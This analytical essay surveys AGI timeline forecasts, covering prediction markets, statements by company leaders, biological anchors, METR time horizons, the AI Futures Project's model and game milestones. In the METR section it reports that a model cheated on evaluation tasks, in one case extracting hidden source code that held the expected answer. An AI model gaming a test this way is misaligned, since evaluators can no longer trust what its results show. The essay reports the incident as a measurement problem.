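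The maths criterion has a similar problem. It allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the internet probably had more in its data. On a strict reading, such a model is disqualified however good it is at maths. Montezuma's Revenge may be less of an obstacle, although no company earns anything by demonstrating that its AI can learn the game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) at one point had a median of April 2026 for learning it in under 30 minutes, but only 62 people had made a forecast.

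These obstacles can't explain everything, because the median for the weaker question then moved earlier by almost a year between July and October 2026 under the same criteria. The median for the stronger question moved earlier by about two years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that period, which is the obvious explanation, though the figures don't prove it.

On 26 October 2026, the forecasters' 25% date for the weak question was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of them may not have updated their forecasts. Others may believe that a suitable system already exists and that the judges will eventually backdate the result. The median therefore reflects both when the forecasters expect AGI and how they expect the three judges to interpret an exam rule.

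### Bets on AGI

A prediction market rewards traders for correcting a price they think is wrong, but that price depends just as much on how the question is worded. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refers to the Metaculus question, whose median was 18 October 2025 when the market opened. But the market resolves to yes only if "industry experts" agree that someone has achieved weak AGI. The price stood at 29% at one point before the deadline. One trader bet on no because of the Metaculus question's Montezuma's Revenge and "unified" requirements, while another person refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

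Manifold's copy of the stronger question uses Metaculus's criteria and has shown an expected date of 2036. That is later than any Metaculus median for the question in the table above, but it doesn't necessarily mean the traders disagree with Metaculus, because an expected date is an average, and a small chance of AGI in 2080 raises an average much more than a median.

In Manifold's *AGI When?* market, one trader bet heavily on "after 2025" without considering what would happen if AGI arrived after the last year on the scale, and then feared losing everything if it came in 2051 or later. Long-range markets also give traders little reason to correct a price, since someone who is right about 2040 has to wait until then for most of the reward.

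### What company leaders and sceptics mean by their dates

Heads of AI companies mostly name earlier dates than the AI Impacts or LEAP respondents. NDTV collected several of these statements in May 2026, and Marcus quotes both of Hassabis's. The table also includes the forecast in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from investor Nathan Benaich's yearly State of AI Report, and one from blogger Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten.

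| Who | When | Date given | What it is a date for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | In 5 to 10 years | All human cognitive capabilities, including the highest creativity and physical intelligence |
| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | AGI, presumably in the same sense |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Quoted in May 2026 | Not much later than 2027 | AI better than humans at almost everything |
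| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | By 2028 | "Superintelligence" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | AI smarter than the smartest human |
| Gary Marcus, critic | 2026 | Not this decade | The same as Hassabis in January |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | By early 2026 | In about ten years | Any economically valuable task, at human level or better |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | September 2026 | None | Human-level intelligence, which he thinks language models can't reach |
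| State of AI Report | October 2026 | 2027 | "AGI", undefined |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | 2026 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs |

Hassabis brought his date forward by several years within about four months. In January he said that systems were "nowhere near" the creativity he had in mind and still a long way off in robotics. Soon after the May statement, he told an audience at Stanford that AGI was likely in 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus treats the two forecasts as a contradiction, but their ranges meet in 2031, and a forecaster can reasonably revise a date. Hassabis did not explain which of the missing abilities now looked closer, which makes the change harder to judge. If AGI arrived in early 2031, both his later forecast and Marcus's "not this decade" would be right.

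Altman's forecast is harder to compare because he prefers a different term. In the January interview, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Altman considers AGI underdefined and wants everyone to agree that it has already been reached and move on to superintelligence. Hassabis replied that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. If a company can declare AGI reached and start forecasting something else, its earlier AGI forecasts are very hard to prove wrong.

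Even a fairly specific forecast can mislead. In 2025, Anthropic predicted AI on the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. One reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, a list compiled by jessicata, took this to mean AI that would do tasks that take a laureate hours, days or perhaps weeks. On that reading, the company was not promising Nobel-level discoveries, which take years, though its forecast is easy to read that way.

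LeCun's objection, like the AAAI survey result, is about a method rather than a date. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI arriving in 2026 or 2027.

The State of AI Report's entire forecast is "AGI 2027." In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of whether anyone can grade that forecast, Lee (2026) compares it with LEAP's 2050 and Daniel Kokotajlo's modelled date of mid-2028 for an automated coder. The dates are up to 23 years apart, but they refer to three different things, and the report does not define AGI. Lee allows that the forecast may be more a flourish for the report's tenth year than a measurement, and that leaving AGI undefined could even be the honest choice while nobody agrees on a definition.

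The "AGI 2027" forecast has no measurable threshold, which is odd for a report that normally grades its forecasts carefully. The report has graded 69 of them since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Last year, for instance, it predicted that AI agents would make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that spending on advertising aimed at these agents would reach $5 billion. It marked this as a miss because nobody could show that either figure had been reached. Without a threshold, the researchers who told Cybernews that AGI already exists could call "AGI 2027" correct today.

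Alexander's forecast does better simply by giving a definition and three probabilities, and by separating the arrival of the technology from its effects. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Someone planning a career may care more about that delay than about the date of AGI.

### How far to trust the people building it

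Company leaders see models months before the public does and know what their researchers plan to try next. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months tends to take six to eighteen. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reaches much the same conclusion, but the two sources are not independent, because 80,000 Hours also published Todd's 2025 case for AGI by 2030.

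AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less flattering. Of five prominent forecasts it had settled by September 2026, it counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The misses include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. This assessment and Todd's can both be right, because the ledger picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and gives no credit for being nearly on time, while Todd's rule counts a year's delay as a small error. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Musk has since moved his date to the end of 2026, though the article misstates the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey by seven years.

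Leaders also have money at stake. Predicting that AGI is near helps a company raise funds and recruit staff, and Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013. Sceptics have interests too. Marcus is known for doubting the industry, and LeCun has founded a company based on a rival approach. These interests don't show that any of them is insincere, but a statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Hassabis insisted in January that his own industry's systems were nowhere near AGI.

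Inside knowledge is probably most useful for forecasting the next year or so, because a leader may already have seen an early version of the product. It helps less with forecasting 2030, because the outcome will depend on research that nobody has done yet. Todd's rule covers promises about the coming months, and no comparable record exists for forecasts of AGI.

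## Forecasts built from trends and models

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend have to explain more of their reasoning than a panellist or company leader, who can name a date for AGI without justifying it. They pick something measurable, estimate how fast it is growing and decide how much of it an advanced AI would need. A critic can then change any of these and see how far the date moves. The amount needed is usually the least certain figure, because nobody has yet built such an AI.

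### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then when somebody could afford it. Because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, she based her estimates of the computation on biology and called them biological anchors.

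The lowest anchor is the computation one person's brain does from birth to about the age of thirty. A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor is the computation done by the brains of all our ancestors since nervous systems first evolved, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave the most weight to anchors between these, based on neural networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain. She estimated how much training these networks would need by extrapolating from the networks of the time.

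The date depends on how quickly such a training run becomes affordable as chips get cheaper, developers spend more, and better algorithms reach the same result with less computation. Suppose that training would take 10³⁰ operations with today's algorithms, and that the largest run anyone can afford is 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, budgets double every two years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two and a half years, the gap closes at 1.3 doublings a year, and the run becomes affordable in about ten years.

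A requirement a thousand times larger would add only about eight years, so the method can produce a usable date from a very rough estimate. But the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which corresponds to 43 years at the same pace.

Cotra's median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Her assumptions about growth turned out to be cautious. She had expected algorithmic progress to halve the computing requirement every two to three years, but the research organisation Epoch AI later estimated the halving time for language models at about eight months. In the example above, the faster rate alone cuts the wait from ten years to five and a half.

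Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that brains and AIs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is very little help in estimating how much the other needs. His objection seems right for the middle anchors. The evolution anchor is easier to defend as a rough upper limit, since evolution produced intelligence through a process that involved no understanding.

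### Davidson's model of automated research

Cotra's trends mostly reflect the pace of human researchers. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 in which AI increasingly does the research. The model centers on effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can take over more cognitive tasks, including some in chip design and AI research. Automating those tasks makes effective compute grow faster, so AI takes over further tasks sooner.

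A simplified version shows why this matters late rather than early. If AI does a share f of a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 20% of the work makes it 1.25 times as fast and automating half makes it twice as fast, but automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Davidson's own equations are more complicated, partly because research also needs chips to run experiments on. His central estimate was that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. (Whether such a loop could keep accelerating without more chips is a separate dispute.)

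His model still relied on the biological anchors to estimate how much computation full automation requires. Effective compute also gives little idea of what an AI can do in a given year. Forecasters have since turned to measures of performance, above all METR's.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

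METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. The tasks come from three collections, which range from single steps that take seconds to machine-learning problems that take about a day. Each AI model attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. One way to write it is:

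chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. An imaginary agent with h at four hours and k at 0.85 would have a 91% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 76% on a one-hour task and 24% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 80%, would be 47 minutes.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the work, though critics of the figure object that nobody would keep an engineer who failed half the time. If an automatic test can tell a correct program from a wrong one, the agent can try again, and four independent attempts at 50% would include at least one success 94% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that misinterprets a task tends to do so each time, and much work has no such test. METR also publishes the 80%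 horizon, which forecasters who care about reliability can use instead.

### Why the scale runs out at 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, a tester needs many tasks that the agent usually fails, and METR is running short of them. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, the current version of its test, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

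The result for Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model of February 2026, shows this effect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. When an agent passes nearly every task in the test, a curve with a horizon of 20 hours fits the results almost as well as one with a horizon of 60. METR therefore treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable, and for Claude Mythos Preview it reported only "at least 16 hours".

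Later models have been even harder to place on the scale. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon is much longer if these attempts count as successes than if they count as failures, so METR did not consider the measurement robust. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

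*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended test that METR published on 20 November. The test adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. A rougher approach is to infer the horizon from an index of general capability. Todd used Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. This assumes that the old relation between the index and the horizon still holds at lengths where METR had hardly any tasks.

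### From 16 hours to a working year

With a starting point and a doubling time, anyone can extend the trend:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / starting length)

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The dates below start from 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Target for the 50% horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
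|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| A working year | 7.0 | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the real dates could be earlier. If the true figure is 32 hours, each target would arrive one doubling time sooner. Requiring higher reliability would make the dates later. METR put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which is 2.4 doublings below 16 hours, so the 80% horizon would reach each target about nine months later at the faster pace and 17 months later at the slower one.

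The choice of doubling time makes more difference than either. The seven-month figure is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the four-month figure is for the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It argues that the fast growth is temporary because developers had been spending very little of their computing budget on reinforcement learning and so could multiply that spending quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. On that argument, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027.

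The slowdown has not appeared so far. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for both trends and predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. Todd made the same mistake in early 2025, when many of his forecasts lay halfway between the old pace and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. These errors are a good reason to prefer a four-month doubling time for the near future, but a weaker reason to use it all the way to 2028, because under the argument about computing budgets the slowdown may not appear until 2027.

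Even if the horizon reached a working year on schedule, the result need not be AGI. The tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are all software tasks, and each comes with everything the agent needs to complete it. A person's year of work usually involves changes of plan by colleagues, customer complaints and learning on the job, and is seldom a single problem with a test at the end. No task in the test involves a conversation with a manager, so a one-year horizon would not show how much supervision the agent needs. An AI could also reach that horizon without the physical intelligence or continual learning that Hassabis requires of AGI.

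An AGI that could do tasks of any length at least as reliably as a person might have no length at which it fails half the time. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. Some forecasters conclude that the doublings must speed up before AGI arrives. If they are right, AGI could also come while the last measured horizon is still modest.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

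In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, author and investor Ramez Naam compares these horizons with AI's performance inside the companies that build it. OpenAI and Google have published how often their own models succeed at tasks of different lengths in their researchers' daily work. Naam estimates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks that take about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's trend are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure already includes his correction for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

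METR had expected some gap. The people it times are skilled but usually new to the problem, and someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. That explains much of the gap, but not all. A constant gap wouldn't matter much to a forecast, since a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap is widening.

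This is the best evidence against simply extrapolating the trend, but it has a weakness. Researchers choose which tasks to give an AI, and they probably assign harder work as the tools improve, which would hold down the success rate even while the AI gets better. METR's tasks, by contrast, stay the same from one model to the next.

METR's November results also suggest that clean tasks overstate AI's abilities. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Unlike code or mathematics, a research idea has no quick automatic check that developers could use as a reward in training. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts the difference between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

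### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. It also maintains a mathematical model that combines METR's measurements with a feedback loop like Davidson's. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated coder is far narrower than AGI, but the group expects it to speed up all later progress.

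The calculation starts with trends in computing power, research staff and algorithms, which determine how fast effective compute grows. It then converts effective compute into coding ability, which the original version measured by METR's time horizon. The forecaster sets the horizon that an automated coder would need. As AI takes over coding, and later the choice of experiments, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. The group runs the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The forecast probability that the coder arrives by a given year is the share of runs in which it does.

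Each forecaster chooses their own inputs and then adjusts the output for whatever they think the calculation leaves out. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had switched to Time Horizon 1.1, added three new models, and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

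The remaining reason was Kokotajlo's judgement. He had assumed that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that cut brings the date forward by a little over six months. No measurement shows whether one year or three is right, and the group later acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon is.

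The assumed acceleration matters at least as much. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from 3.1 hours in April 2026, it would reach one working year in about May 2029. Kokotajlo's median was around a year earlier, mainly because he expected the doubling time to shrink. Small changes in how quickly it shrinks can move the date by years, and there is little data for estimating that rate.

### Coding uplift and revenue

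In August the group added two other ways to set the requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when an automated coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

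The forecast's accuracy depends on the estimate of present uplift, and estimates differ widely. The table changes only Kokotajlo's guess for present uplift and keeps his other two.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff in April | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
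| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | Lower figure from the same study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

METR thinks its study's figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figures from Anthropic's staff are probably too high. The growth rate is also unreliable. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months, but the earlier figure is the median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from another survey. Kokotajlo's figure of five months is a compromise between an adjusted version of this trend and the slower pace his colleagues believe in.

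The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecaster extends that relation and guesses how much a company would be earning when it gets an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

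All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would mean more if different people had set the inputs. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but admits it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. It also publishes the model with adjustable inputs. The group's inputs are still guesses, but critics can substitute their own values and see where they disagree.

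The forecasters adjust the model's output before adopting it. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the calculation seemed overconfident. Lifland also moves his dates later, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone when his own median was 2030. By August he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. That month the group also specified that its forecasts assume development as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

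### The November revision

These dates were outdated in less than three months. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they were right, progress would not be 12 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run.

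The AI Futures Project worked out that the use of AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with a new forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to what many people mean by AGI, will arrive before 2028.

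The forecasters reached their estimate in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took the existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date among those was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence, but the result comes from a small and unusual part of the model's range. When reality falls in the outer 4% of a forecast, the model may be wrong, and then the remaining simulations are unreliable too. The forecasters call their search for the error highly preliminary.

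Outsiders can't check much of the new evidence. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help competitors. Cotra wants much more concrete evidence made public, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

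The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If much of the acceleration came from spending, the feedback loop is weaker than the AI Futures Project assumes.

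Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks many forecasters should have moved their dates months ago because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. The simple extrapolations don't settle the matter, because several use Anthropic's own index, its staff's estimates of their productivity, or its ratings of how much work AI does. If Anthropic has overestimated its acceleration, those forecasts will all be too early.

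## How earlier forecasts about games and other milestones turned out

Forecasters have predicted dates for milestones smaller than AGI, and many of those dates have passed. These forecasts can already be checked, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. Games offer some of the clearest cases because it is easy to tell whether a program has beaten the champion.

### Forecasts for Go

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, predicted the progress of computer chess much better than that of Go. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls predicting that a program would first win a match against the reigning world champion in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. For years he also told people that Go programs would not reach world champion level until about 2035, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Levy's chess article was about "brute force programs", which improved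 fairly steadily as computers got faster. AlphaGo used a new method, so extending an old trend helped less in predicting when programs would master Go.

Wired also reported that Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, expected the problem to take about another decade. But nobody had systematically surveyed experts on computer Go, and some AI researchers had said publicly, before DeepMind announced any win, that Coulom was too pessimistic. The famous ten-year error was therefore made by some prominent people, and a proper survey might have found a wider range of dates.

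AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016, a result that was difficult to forecast even two months earlier. In January, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in all five of their games, but experts still thought Lee might win, according to Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Lee recalls in Google's *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory when he was invited to play.

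### Seven game milestones

AI Impacts ran its first survey in May and June 2016, soon after Lee's defeat, and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. The table covers seven of them. The forecast dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Each is the year by which the respondents, taken together, expected a 50% chance that AI would have reached the milestone.

| Milestone | Limit on practice | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
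|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | None | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | None | 2022 | Close in 2019, but disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | None | 2025 | Met in 2020 for the usual 57 games |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | None | 2019 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games | 20 minutes of play | 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
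| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game | Under 10 minutes of play | 2028 | Open |
| Beat the best Go players | As many games as they have played | 2034 | Open |

The poker program Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, including a World Series champion. It didn't enter the World Series, but Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly*, his 2023 review of the surveys, that all three judges accepted the result.

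The StarCraft forecast is harder to grade. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, but that doesn't show it would beat the best of them half the time. The full description in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey also limits the AI to a video of the screen, whereas AlphaStar received a list of units. Alexander marked the milestone as unmet, though a less strict judge could reasonably say that AI met it three years early.

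Alexander also marked the Atari milestone as unmet, which seems too harsh. His table describes it as beating the best human players, but the survey asked only about beating professional game testers. In 2020, five years before the forecast date, Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual set. The milestone could still count as unmet because the survey said "all Atari games", and there are many more than 57.

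Angry Birds was the one clear case where forecasters expected AI to succeed too early. Respondents in 2016 gave at least a 90% chance that AI would have beaten the best players by the time Alexander wrote, and it hadn't. Respondents in 2022 again expected AI to reach this milestone before any other on the list, in 2024.

One possible reason is that a company gains little from winning at Angry Birds. The 2023 survey counts a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible before anyone demonstrates it, so it is hard to prove that such a forecast was too early.

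A forecast's grade can also depend on how analysts combine the survey answers. Alexander gives mid-2024 as the 2016 forecast for Go with a human amount of practice, almost ten years earlier than the date in the table. He apparently took the median answer, while AI Impacts averaged everyone's curves. The forecast was too early if Alexander's date is used, but the date in the table is still eight years away.

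### Practice and learning speed

AI has met or nearly met three of the four milestones for which the survey set no limit on practice, each time ahead of the forecast. It has not clearly met any of the three milestones that limit practice.

The Go question illustrates the difference. It includes estimates that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and that Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. To meet this milestone, a program would have to reach the same level with one two-thousandth of AlphaGo's practice. Progress at Go since 2016 has mostly produced stronger players, whereas the milestone requires learning from far fewer games.

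Neither of two lines of research matches the conditions of the survey's Atari milestone, which allows 20 minutes of play and no game-specific knowledge. The Atari 100K benchmark for fast learning allows six times as much play. A frontier model might do well in 20 minutes, but its training data probably included guides to many of these games.

Playing a randomly chosen computer game is the most relevant of the seven milestones to general intelligence. The AI is allowed to train on other games first, as a person would have done, and only has to play as well as a novice. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't show whether this milestone has been met, because the milestone covers a random choice from all computer games, "including difficult ones", and the ARC-AGI-3 games are all turn-based puzzles on the same kind of grid.

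Respondents in 2016 expected AI to learn random games long before it became good at advanced mathematics. They predicted that it would match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard university maths contest, in 2050, and routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish in 2059. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. People still disagree about whether it can learn an ordinary video game, so games would not have given early warning of the progress in mathematics.

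### When AI Impacts asked again

Alexander found the 2016 respondents impressively accurate across all 32 milestones. By 2023, six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six were late or overdue. The 2022 respondents did much worse. They expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after the poker program Pluribus. Nine milestones came earlier than they forecast and none came later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

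This result partly reflects when Alexander did his grading. Every median date from the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so in 2023 a forecast could have proved too late but not yet too early. The eight surprises are still too many, because good forecasters should see about three of 32 milestones arrive before the date to which they gave a 10% chance, and these eight had arrived within a year of the survey.

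Some respondents may have assumed that AI Impacts wouldn't ask about something AI had already done, and so looked for a harder meaning in the poker question. Alexander tested this explanation by looking at ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. The judges found that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. These errors aren't independent, since one product caused them all, but the explanation doesn't fit them because AI hadn't yet met those milestones when the survey was taken.

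Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would have stayed the same. The median shift was three years. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did.

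### Game results and AGI dates

Researchers don't seem to have moved their AGI forecasts earlier when AI won at games. By autumn 2019, AI had beaten professionals at poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared new forecasts from 49 researchers with the ones they had given in a 2016 survey. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift could be chance. A new and larger sample, which answered a slightly easier question, gave 2060. The 2016 survey gave 2058 when analysed in the same way.

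Grace and colleagues' respondents moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Over the same year, their dates for the 32 milestones moved one year earlier on average, and none of the changes in the seven game milestones was statistically significant. Perhaps researchers think that games reveal little about AGI, or they may answer the two kinds of question without comparing them. The second explanation would fit the large gap between their dates for tasks and for occupations.

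### Every game on Steam by 2027

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam in 2027, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel's (2026) podcast discussion with Erdil and Kokotajlo. The forecast would include long strategy and role-playing games as well as puzzles. Erdil's median date for full automation is nevertheless 2040.

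He therefore expects AI to master games about thirteen years before it automates work. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *AI GameStore* that a machine which excelled at all conceivable human games would show human-like general intelligence. Steam doesn't contain every conceivable game, but it is probably the closest collection on sale. If both of Erdil's forecasts are right, AI will pass something close to the broadest game test long before it can replace people at work.

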